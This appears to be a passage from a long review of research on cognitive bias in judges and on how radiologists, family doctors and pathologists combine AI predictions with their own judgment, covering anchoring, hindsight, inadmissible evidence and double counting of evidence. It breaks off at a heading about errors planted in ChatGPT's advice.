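Whether experiments on judges can teach us about AI review depends largely on which explanation of anchoring is right. If anchors only distort how people use a scale, experiments on damages and prison terms are useful for understanding reviewers who check grades, percentages and risk scores. They are of little use for understanding reviewers who check diagnoses or statements of fact, even if those reviewers often accept wrong output for other reasons, such as trust in the machine.

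### What replications did to the explanations

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) state in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that selective accessibility "has been falsified", citing work by Harris and colleagues in 2019 and Bahník in 2021. Englich also supported it with an experiment in which numbers shown too briefly for people to notice changed their estimates of car prices and temperatures. Röseler and colleagues report that a later study failed to reproduce a similar finding by another team.

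Their own experiments tested an older explanation, in which people start at the anchor and adjust away from it but stop too soon. If so, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. In four preregistered experiments with 898 participants, time limits made no reliable difference. One of the tests was weak, because participants with a time limit did not report feeling more hurried than those without one.

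The anchors still worked when people typed in a number. In the first experiment, participants' estimates of river lengths were 1,567 km longer on average with high anchors than with low ones, although the rivers in the two sets had the same average length. Anchoring mostly disappeared in the two experiments where participants marked a visual scale or chose between two options. Scale distortion could explain this, since those participants did not have to give a number. But the researchers had not set out to test scale distortion, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

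Bystranowski and colleagues doubted both explanations. Selective accessibility predicts a stronger effect when people are first asked whether the right answer is above or below the anchor, because the question makes them consider the anchor seriously. Scale distortion predicts a weaker effect when the answer has a fixed upper limit. The meta-analysis found no reliable support for either prediction, but the studies it compared differed in many other ways, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

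Imhoff and Nickolaus object that earlier experiments forced participants to judge whether the anchor was too high or too low, which no real judge has to do with an irrelevant number. They cite an experiment by Englich in which a spectator shouted a proposed sentence into the courtroom, and note that the anchoring effect can disappear when participants aren't asked the comparison question. This objection has less force for AI review, because the reviewer's job is to decide whether the output is too high, too low or right.

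The fourth dice study therefore deserves less confidence than the three on sentencing, which don't depend on any explanation of why anchors work. The result for happy students is also doubtful. Englich and Soder derived it from selective accessibility, reasoning that happy people think less thoroughly and so find fewer facts that match the anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat findings about what strengthens or weakens anchoring. The broader attempt found that anchoring was robust, but that mental load, forewarning and enjoyment of hard thinking did not change it in the ways the original research had claimed.

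### How large the effect is, and whether expertise reduces it

Anchoring in general is among the more secure findings in psychology. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that a large replication project in 2014 found effects two to three times larger than the original ones. In their own preregistered experiment, 475 German law students sentenced a man for killing his partner's lover with a bottle. The prosecution asked for 105 or 153 months and the defence for 27 or 75, and the students did not have to answer a comparison question. Both sides' demands influenced the sentences.

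Imhoff and Nickolaus, using a larger sample, found that the order of the demands made no difference. Englich had reported lower sentences when the defence spoke first and had suggested that courts reconsider their procedure, a recommendation that now has much less support. They also found signs that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, so an average sentence between the two demands need not mean that individual students compromised.

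The meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, which covers 93 effects from 29 studies, gives the best estimate of how strongly anchors affect legal decisions in general. The average *d* was 0.58 when researchers compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and 0.91 when they compared a low anchor with a high one. The second figure should be larger because the two anchors pull judgments in opposite directions. The dice studies also compared low and high anchors, and their effects of 0.71 to 0.83 are unremarkable by comparison.

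If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 means there is about a 66% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw a high anchor would give a higher figure than a randomly chosen person who saw none. If anchors had no effect, the chance would be 50%. So anchors matter a good deal on average, but many people who see a high anchor still give a lower answer than people who see none.

The true effects are probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Small studies in the meta-analysis tended to report large effects, and small studies with weak results seemed to be missing. The researchers used a standard method to estimate the missing results and add them back in, which reduced the averages to 0.40 and 0.62. These effects are still substantial, but the figures are approximate. The researchers warn that such corrections work poorly when true effects vary between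 studies, as they seem to here.

The study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) is as famous as the dice experiment but provides much weaker evidence. The lawyers who saw a nine were chosen at random, but the times of the prisoners' hearings were not, as the study's critics pointed out. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* uses simulations to argue that the study overestimates the effect of these times on rulings. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to end the session with refusals, even without being hungry. The parole figures should therefore carry little weight as evidence that tired reviewers miss more AI errors.

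Any protection that legal expertise gives against anchoring seems to be modest. The meta-analysis mentions a possible protective effect in its abstract, but its evidence for one is weak. Legal professionals had an average *d* of 0.49 against 0.64 for lay people in studies with a control group, and 0.84 against 0.94 in studies without one. Chance could easily explain both differences (p = 0.30 and p = 0.54). The 2,177 professionals also included 244 law students.

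Training may do more in other kinds of work. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, a 2025 conference abstract on two preregistered experiments, reports that expertise made people less susceptible to anchors. The researchers created this expertise by training participants before having them estimate quantities by eye. Unlike sentencing, that task has correct answers people can learn from.

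## Judges and framing, hindsight and evidence they must ignore

Experiments with dice and street addresses are a poor guide to how well reviewers check AI output that is not a number, such as a diagnosis or a paragraph of reasons. Guthrie and colleagues also gave the magistrate judges in their 2001 study four tests that did not rely on an irrelevant figure, and found a significant effect in every one. The judges did somewhat better than lay people on framing and on a common mistake about probability, but not on hindsight or in rating themselves.

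### Gains, losses and self-ratings

In the framing test, some judges read a description of a settlement as a gain, and others read a description of the same settlement as a loss. Suppose a trial has an even chance of ending in an award of $100,000 or in nothing. Ignoring legal costs, a settlement of $50,000 is worth the same on average as going to trial. Accepting it gives the plaintiff a sure gain and the defendant a sure loss. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) explains that people take excessive risks to avoid sure losses. A judge looking at the case from the defendant's side should therefore be less inclined to recommend settling.

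The same researchers later gave judges a contract case in which a mistake cost either the buyer or the seller the same amount, and the judges treated the two differently. In a blog post on that work, Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges should "imagine the opposite" by asking whether they would rule the same way if the parties' positions were reversed, but they suspect that framing will still influence cases.

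The magistrates also showed an egocentric bias, which is a tendency to rate oneself too favourably. Researchers can detect it only in a group, because any one judge may be better than most colleagues, but most judges can't be. The bias matters here because the legal system often relies on judges to say whether they can disregard something, and many are sure that they can. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) quotes several American judges who say that sympathy for a litigant plays no part in their rulings, then reports experiments suggesting that it does.

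### An appeal whose result the judges knew

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In the 2001 test, a prisoner had sued over negligent medical care. The trial court dismissed the claim and, because he had brought similar ones before, ordered him to get the chief judge's permission before filing any more. The magistrates read one of three results of his appeal, then said which result had been most likely. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, give the answers:

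| Result the judges read | Chose "lesser sanction" | Chose "affirmed" | Chose "vacated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser sanction | 38.6% | 40.4% | 21.1% |
| Affirmed | 7.4% | 81.5% | 11.1% |
| Vacated | 20.4% | 27.8% | 51.9% |

The percentages of each group that chose the result they had read add up to 172%. If the result had made no difference, all three groups would have answered alike, and the percentages would add up to about 100%.

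The wording may have inflated the effect, because the researchers asked which outcome was "most likely to have occurred" just after telling the judges which one did, and some judges may have repeated it. Knowing the result can also be a good reason to change one's mind, since a magistrate who learns that an appeal court upheld an order has learned something about how appeal courts rule. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats an outcome as possible evidence about the decision that led to it. Hindsight could do more harm in rulings about negligence. According to research quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, the evidence on its effect in those rulings is clear for students and potential jurors but "sparse and mixed" for judges.

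### A falling barrel

The mistake about probability, known as the inverse fallacy, is to confuse the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. The magistrates read about a barrel that fell on a passer-by as workers hoisted it into a warehouse. Workers secured barrels negligently one time in 1,000. A negligently secured barrel had a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a safely secured one had a 1% chance. The magistrates were asked how likely it was that negligence caused the accident.

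Suppose workers secure 100,000 barrels. They secure 100 negligently, and 90 of those fall. They secure the other 99,900 safely, and 999 of those fall. So negligence accounts for only 90 of the 1,089 falls, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%. About as many chose 76–100%, apparently because they took the 90% chance that a negligently secured barrel falls as the answer.

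Fewer than 20% of doctors had solved a nearly identical medical problem in an earlier study, so the judges did comparatively well. But the judges only had to choose one of four ranges, so a quarter of them would have been right by guessing. Reviewers of AI output face the same problem whenever a tool screens for something rare. A radiologist who reads that a tool flags 90% of bleeds can't conclude that 90% of flagged scans contain one.

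### Evidence that judges had to ignore

A judge sitting without a jury often has to read evidence to rule it inadmissible. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested whether judges can then decide the case as if they had never seen that evidence. They recruited 265 judges at five conferences. For each case, a control group read only the facts, and another group also read inadmissible information.

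In one case, a consultant named Jones claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit over breakfast. A waitress thought she had overheard the promise, and the studio's owner was in a coma. Some judges also had to rule on whether the studio could use a recording of Jones talking to his lawyer, in which he admitted that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. The law protects such conversations so that clients will be honest with their lawyers. Of the judges who never learned of the recording, 55.6% ruled for Jones, compared with 29.2% of those who ruled that it was privileged and so had to ignore it.

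Comparing the control group only with judges who excluded the recording could mislead, because those judges chose to exclude it and might differ from the rest. But including the 12 judges who allowed the studio to use the recording barely changes the result. Of all 36 judges who read it, 10 (28%) ruled for Jones. Those who allowed it ruled for him 25% of the time, almost as often as those who excluded it. The comparison is rough because only 12 judges allowed the recording, but there is no sign that excluding it reduced its influence. Some judges seem to have expected this and wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, including one who added a box marked "recuse self" and ticked it.

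The table lists this case with others from the same research. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) reports the result for the old fraud convictions, and the blog post *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011) reports the result for the confession.

| What some judges knew | Decision | Judges who didn't know | Judges who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's private demand for $175,000 | Median award | $600,000 | $500,000 |
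| Plaintiff's private demand for $10 million | Median award | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Jones's talk with his lawyer | Ruled for Jones | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Plaintiff's old convictions for swindling | Median award | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Confession after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |
| Drugs and a murder weapon found in a search | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |

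The demands came from failed settlement talks, and the judges read a reminder that the demands were inadmissible. The average awards moved much further than the medians, falling from $1,396,000 to $612,000 in one comparison and rising from $808,000 to $2,210,000 in the other. The $10 million demand had a clear effect here. The same figure had a doubtful effect when the plaintiff mentioned it as somebody else's award on television, which was less relevant to his own claim.

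The effect of the swindling convictions was only marginally significant. Judges also had trouble ignoring the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing.

The confession and the search are the exceptions. The confession result is weak evidence, because at most 105 judges, all from one Arizona county, decided that case. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with a true rise in convictions of up to about 18 percentage points. The evidence on searches is much stronger. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments in which 900 state and federal judges again made similar rulings whether or not they knew what the police had found.

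### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Blinking on the Bench* proposes that judges usually start from a quick intuition and sometimes override it by reasoning carefully, which would explain both the failures and the successes. To test this, the researchers gave 252 Florida trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but 69% of the judges said ten.

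The judges solved 1.23 of the three puzzles on average, slightly more than students at the University of Michigan and slightly fewer than students at Harvard. Nearly a third solved none and about one in seven solved all three. Years on the bench made no detectable difference. Judges who wrongly answered ten cents expected, on average, 91% of their colleagues to get that puzzle right, while those who answered correctly expected 65%.

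People do better when a puzzle looks harder. If a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and one costs 13 cents more than the other, no answer comes to mind, so people do the sum. A warning seems to help less. Wistrich and Rachlinski report that most undergraduates still answered "10 cents" to the original puzzle when a note underneath said this was wrong.

The judges were solving puzzles at a conference, not deciding cases, and had no reward for accuracy. The results on damages, barrels and appeals came from other groups of judges in earlier studies, so this work can't show whether the judges who miss the puzzles are the ones who are swayed in court.

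### When a legal rule protects the judge

In the search case, a police officer outside a rock concert smelled what he took to be burnt methamphetamine coming from a parked car. Some judges decided whether to give him a warrant to search the boot. Others learned that he had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used to kill a man that day, and they decided whether to admit the evidence. Both groups had to decide whether the officer had probable cause, meaning good enough grounds for a search, before any search took place.

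Guthrie and colleagues suggest several reasons why hindsight had so little effect here. The law on searches is intricate, so judges can tell that they shouldn't rely on intuition. Trial judges also know that law well, and it gives them less discretion than they have over sanctions. The judges in this experiment were also making a ruling, whereas those in the appeal case were making a prediction.

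In the 2011 experiments, knowing what the search had found distorted judges' estimates of how likely it had been to find anything, but it didn't change their rulings. The law on searches probably gave them a way to rule without relying on those estimates, by comparing what the officer saw and smelled with what courts had accepted before. The judges may instead have been influenced by the murder weapon and corrected for it by about the right amount, since mock jurors sometimes overcorrect when told to ignore evidence. The published rulings don't show which explanation is right.

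The rules that failed differed in that they barred information bearing directly on what the judge still had to decide, and provided nothing to put in its place. A rule against using settlement talks forbids the judge to consider one number but doesn't help the judge choose another. The rule protecting Jones's conversation leaves the judge with a waitress's uncertain memory, and the judge must still decide whether the studio promised him the credit.

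The confession fits this account less well. Once a judge has excluded it, deciding whether the defendant is guilty is no more structured than deciding whether a woman consented, yet judges failed to ignore her sexual history. Both cases were criminal, so greater care in criminal trials can't alone explain the difference. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from research on jurors that people disregard information most successfully when they have reason to doubt it, and judges may distrust what a suspect says after the police have ignored a request for a lawyer. The confession may also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

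### A reviewer told to judge independently

Suppose a hospital shows a radiologist an AI tool's reading of a scan and asks for an independent opinion. The reading resembles the recording of Jones because it is usually informative, yet the radiologist has to ignore it. The experiments on judges give little reason to think that the instruction will be enough, because judges who had themselves ruled the recording inadmissible made much the same decisions as those who had admitted it.

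A structured task should help reviewers more when they apply a settled rule to known facts than when they must judge what is true. A clerk who checks an AI decision on a benefit claim can compare the applicant's income with a legal limit and look for each required document. Like the judge in the search case, the clerk can reach a decision without first forming a view about whether the AI is right. A radiologist who has to decide whether a faint patch is blood can't do this, because the decision is itself a belief about what the patch is. A checklist may direct attention to the right parts of the scan, but the radiologist still has to form that belief, and hindsight distorted beliefs even among judges who ruled correctly. This is an inference from experiments that involved no AI.

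Reviewers also can't rely on their own sense of which outputs need care. The judges who gave the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle were the most confident that it was easy. A plausible AI answer to a familiar question gives reviewers no more sign that it needs care than the puzzle gave those judges.

Courts can also give the case to another judge. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that judges who have learned important facts from settlement talks consider stepping aside, perhaps even when they do not feel influenced. A hospital could likewise send the scan to a radiologist who has not seen the tool's reading, but the handover must not mention that reading. In a 1994 experiment that Guthrie describes, Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos asked Ohio judges to take over a case about an exploding petrol can from a colleague who had fallen ill. The colleague had already excluded a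 letter in which the manufacturer warned customers about the cans, but some judges read a case summary that mentioned it. A quarter of those judges found the manufacturer liable, compared with none of the judges who read nothing about the letter.

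## Radiologists with AI predictions: when following the machine is a mistake

A lawyer who rolls a nine learns nothing about the shoplifter, so any shift towards a nine-month sentence is a mistake. But a radiologist who sees that a good AI tool estimates a 90% chance of pneumonia has learned something about the patient, and would be wrong not to adjust their judgment. This difference is the most serious objection to using experiments on judges to predict how people will review AI. To show that people made a mistake, researchers who use a worthless number only have to show that it influenced them. If the number is informative, researchers also have to show that its influence was too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction.

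The experiments on inadmissible evidence don't answer the objection, because judges had a legal duty to ignore that evidence, whereas hospitals buy AI tools for radiologists to use.

### An AI that was less accurate than promised

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat following an AI's advice as a form of anchoring. They hired 47 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw an AI's prediction and ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched that figure. In the 36 test cases, the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions.

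Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The researchers conclude that time helps people adjust away from an anchor. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero, and Röseler and colleagues failed to support the underlying theory in their own experiments with time limits. In a blog post on the study, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) points out that participants may have deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to, in which case extra time would have given them more chance to find one.

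The second experiment had 479 participants, some of whom never saw the AI's predictions. The AI was right 60% of the time and lacked three useful facts that the participants could see. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, participants who hadn't seen its prediction were right 61.8% of the time. Those who had seen it were right only 36% to 44%, depending on how the researchers allocated time and whether they disclosed the AI's confidence. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring bias.

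Collins replies that using information is not a bias just because the information turns out to be bad. A rough calculation supports this. People working alone were right about 62% of the time, or odds of 1.6 to 1. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, or odds of 5.7 to 1. If their errors were independent, then whenever the two disagreed the odds favoured the AI by about 3.5 to 1, and a sensible participant would usually have deferred to it. At the AI's true accuracy the odds were roughly even, so the participants were misled mainly by the figure they had been given.

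Overall accuracy was also almost the same with the AI (61.0% to 61.9%) as without it (61.9%), so people gained about as much from its correct answers as they lost from its mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues accept that anchoring on a correct prediction helps. Collins adds that, among the groups who saw the AI, those that followed fewer wrong predictions also followed fewer right ones. The experiment shows that an AI can make people give up correct answers they would have reached alone, but not that they were unreasonable to do so.

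Collins thinks people usually rely on algorithms too little, and cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But this could happen because people overruled an AI that was better than them too often, or because they followed one that was worse too often.

### Two hundred radiologists and a better machine

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating these mistakes in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, and they tested professionals. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI estimated the probability of each possible finding from the X-ray alone.

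Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most participants saw different patients under each condition. To see how the AI changed a radiologist's view of the same patient, the researchers had 33 radiologists in Vietnam assess 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

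Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgment of five chest specialists. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks too dense) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. Some of that gain may be because the five specialists whose judgments were used to measure accuracy had also read the history.

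The average effect includes both gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability of a problem, and less accurate when it gave a middling one. The AI also made them less accurate, on average, in cases where they would have been confident on their own that nothing was wrong. These losses answer part of the relevance objection, because more information should not make someone less accurate on average if they combine it correctly. The radiologists were therefore making mistakes even though the AI's predictions were informative.

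Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same 227 radiologists across 15 findings and also found little overall change, with accuracy of 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of improvement in that match. This is a correlation, and it is not statistically significant in some of the smaller samples. Confidence alone did not stop a prosecutor's number from influencing the German lawyers, but a realistic sense of one's own accuracy may help in deciding when to defer.

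### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The AI's prediction then provides evidence of the same strength.

If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the AI has only responded to the same shadow, its report adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A radiologist who raises their estimate to 94% in the second case has counted the shadow twice. Most real cases lie in between, because the AI and the radiologist look at the same image but don't pick up exactly the same things.

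Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two with this equation:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{AI's evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The radiologist's own odds are the odds they gave without the AI. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. Instead, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own. The version that fitted best had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, and assumed that they made no allowance for overlap between the two.

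In the pneumonia example, these weights combine two pieces of 4-to-1 evidence into odds of about 4.9 to 1, or 83%. If the two pieces are independent, the right answer is 94%, so 83% is too low. If the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow the radiologist saw, the right answer is 80%, so 83% is slightly too high. Using the same weights for every patient can therefore make a radiologist trust the AI too little in some cases and too much in others.

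Double counting can explain why the AI made some assessments worse, but giving the AI too little weight can't. A radiologist who only underweighted the AI would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Suppose that 20% of patients have an opacity, a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 40%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will take it as a further sign of an opacity, because 30% is above the usual 20%. Combining the two estimates this way gives 53%, higher than either one. If both rest on the same faint shadow, there is no reason to go above 40%, and the AI's lower estimate may be a reason to come down. Underweighting the AI as well would make the rise smaller but would not reverse it.

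The radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although the researchers calculate that it should have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the assessments by the shift that would result from taking the AI's evidence at face value. The table shows how seeing the AI changed the radiologists' average error, in percentage points, and what the equation predicted:

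| Shift from taking the AI at face value | Share of assessments | Actual change in error | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than warranted | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, larger than warranted | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 |

The actual changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, which is how a useful AI could influence radiologists without helping them on average. The equation predicts the right direction in every row but much smaller changes than occurred, so double counting and underweighting probably don't fully explain them. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and it relies on a statistical estimate of what each radiologist should have concluded.

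Radiologists also differed from one another, and 48% of them became more accurate with the AI. Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, which is some evidence that the errors weren't due to carelessness in an experiment.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case. For airspace opacity, the best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Even when missing an opacity was treated as extremely serious, radiologists took part in only about half the cases, and usually without the AI. A hospital that has radiologists check every AI prediction would be using an arrangement that was rarely the best one in this analysis. The exact split depends on the AI, here a research model from 2019, and on the radiologists, who had seen 50 examples of its output but had not worked with it for long.

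### The same accuracy under two labels

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested whether experts discount a prediction because it comes from an AI or would treat any test this way. In the experiment, 372 Danish family doctors read six written cases of possible urinary tract infection. For each case, they estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. Some read that the result came from an AI tool, and the others that it came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test.

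Both were stated to detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of patients without one. A positive result is therefore twice as common in infected patients as in others (80% against 40%), so it should double the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as common in infected patients (20% against 60%), so it should divide the odds by three.

Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but only about 10.9 after an AI result, 41% less. About a third of the doctors given the AI result barely changed their estimates in most of their cases, compared with 7% of those given the dipstick result. Doctors who ignored the AI were more likely to say they distrusted it or that it was not transparent. They prescribed much like the others but tended to work at clinics that used less technology.

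Huang and colleagues argue that equally accurate results deserve equal weight, but a result that partly repeats what a doctor already knows should count for slightly less, to avoid double counting. The AI used the patient's medical history, including diagnoses and prescriptions, and the doctors had already read some of that history in the case description. A careful doctor might therefore have revised their estimate slightly less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. But this can hardly explain why a third of the doctors almost ignored the AI, and when the researchers tested directly whether doctors were adjusting for the overlap, they found no sign of it.

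In that test, doctors saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the two always agreed. Half the doctors read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick should have added nothing. The other half read that the AI had not used it. The two groups changed their estimates by nearly the same amount, differing by only 0.2 percentage points. In low-risk cases, doctors were almost twice as likely to prescribe antibiotics after a positive AI result and a redundant positive dipstick as after the positive AI result alone. More than 75% thought it important to see the dipstick separately, although fewer than 30% believed they could interpret it better than the AI.

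The doctors also gave the AI's negative results too little weight. They were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Even doctors who did use the AI underweighted its negative results, though they responded to its positive ones about as strongly as to a positive dipstick. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but have no such rule of thumb for a new tool.

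These results weaken the premise that AI output influences a reviewer much as an anchor influences a judge. A number from the dice shifted the sentences junior lawyers gave about as much as a prosecutor's demand did, but the Danish doctors cared a great deal about the source and trusted the AI less than an equally good test. However, the doctors were answering hypothetical questions about a tool they had never used, and their reluctance might fade with practice.

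*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. Agreement rates can't show which happened, because agreement would rise in either case. To find out, the hospital would have to know which flags were wrong, as researchers do when they deliberately supply wrong answers.

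### A test for harmful reliance

Once researchers know which AI outputs are wrong, they can test whether reviewers follow them as readily as the right ones. *d′* measures this discernment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both rates for an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 67.8% of its correct advice and 56.2% of its incorrect advice with one interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% with a richer one. The richer interface led to more correct decisions because most of the advice was correct, but participants were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

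These rates can still make reviewers look more discerning than they are, because people often reach the AI's answer by themselves. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, the averages imply that people who never saw the AI's answers gave the same answer in about 70% of the cases it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. The gap is 20 percentage points, even though these people couldn't have been checking the AI. A fairer test uses the first judgments and final decisions in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* and counts only the cases where the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed.

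Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI about 40 scans, and the AI is right about 30 of them. The radiologist adopts the AI's answer on 24 of those 30 scans and on 8 of the other 10, which is 80% of each group. The radiologist is then right on 26 of the 40 scans, compared with 10 before seeing the AI's answers, but has shown no ability to spot the AI's errors. Adopting its answer on a random 80% of the 40 scans would have done just as well on average.

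Now suppose the AI is right about only 10 of the 40 scans, perhaps because the hospital has begun scanning a different kind of patient. The radiologist still follows the AI 80% of the time and ends up right on 14 scans, compared with 30 before seeing its predictions. A radiologist who could tell the AI's good advice from its bad would have followed it less often.

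## Doctors shown wrong AI answers

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, because the test can give a false negative if there are too few. Pathologists make this estimate by eye and often disagree. Rosbach and colleagues gave the task to 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts first estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI. Two weeks later, they did the same for those images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

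The researchers used a working AI and did not plant any errors. The AI had been trained on one set of breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the images in the experiment and made substantial errors on the rest.

The experts were more accurate with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Some of this gain may come from practice, since everyone used the AI in the second round.

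The AI looks less helpful for deciding whether the sample passes the 25% threshold for the DNA test, which is the purpose of the estimate. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. The researchers report the wrong switches as "negative consultations", which made up 7% of estimates. Average accuracy could still improve because most changes don't cross the threshold. An expert who moves from 70% to 50% when the true figure is 45% is much more accurate but makes the same decision about the test.

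The AI may not have caused all 38. A pathologist who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below it, even without AI. The researchers would have needed a group that repeated the task without the AI to measure how often this happens.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

The countdown did not make negative consultations more common: there were 19 among the 280 estimates made with it and 19 among the 280 made without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with so few cases and such varied errors, a rough calculation suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

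The experts also seemed to rely on the AI more when they had to hurry. Their average reliance was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (p = 0.017), measured with a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1 and ignores the direction in which a person moves. For example, an expert might first estimate 40%, see the AI suggest 80%, and then estimate 30%. The usual weight of advice is −0.25, because the expert moved away from the AI, but this version gives 0.17, as if the expert had followed it a little. It therefore counts ordinary inconsistency between two attempts as reliance, and people in a hurry are probably less consistent.

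A separate analysis tested whether the experts could tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that difference would appear even if they had ignored the AI, because an expert whose first estimate is far off will usually get closer to the truth, and so to an accurate AI figure, by looking at the image again. This objection applies less to the 0.30, which suggests that the experts still moved towards the AI's figure when it was worse than their own.

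More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. At that rate, the most experienced band is about 0.18 below the least experienced, which had only two people. But the measure covers reliance on good advice as well as bad, so experienced pathologists may have used the AI less overall rather than been better at rejecting its errors. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead experienced pathologists to miss accurate suggestions.

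Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when they could see the AI's figure relied on it more. The researchers suggest that feeling reassured leads people to follow the AI, but adopting the AI's figure could also make people more confident. Either way, a hospital that sends cases for a second opinion when the pathologist is unsure could miss some of the AI's errors, because the pathologists who followed the AI most closely tended to feel the least doubt.

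### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

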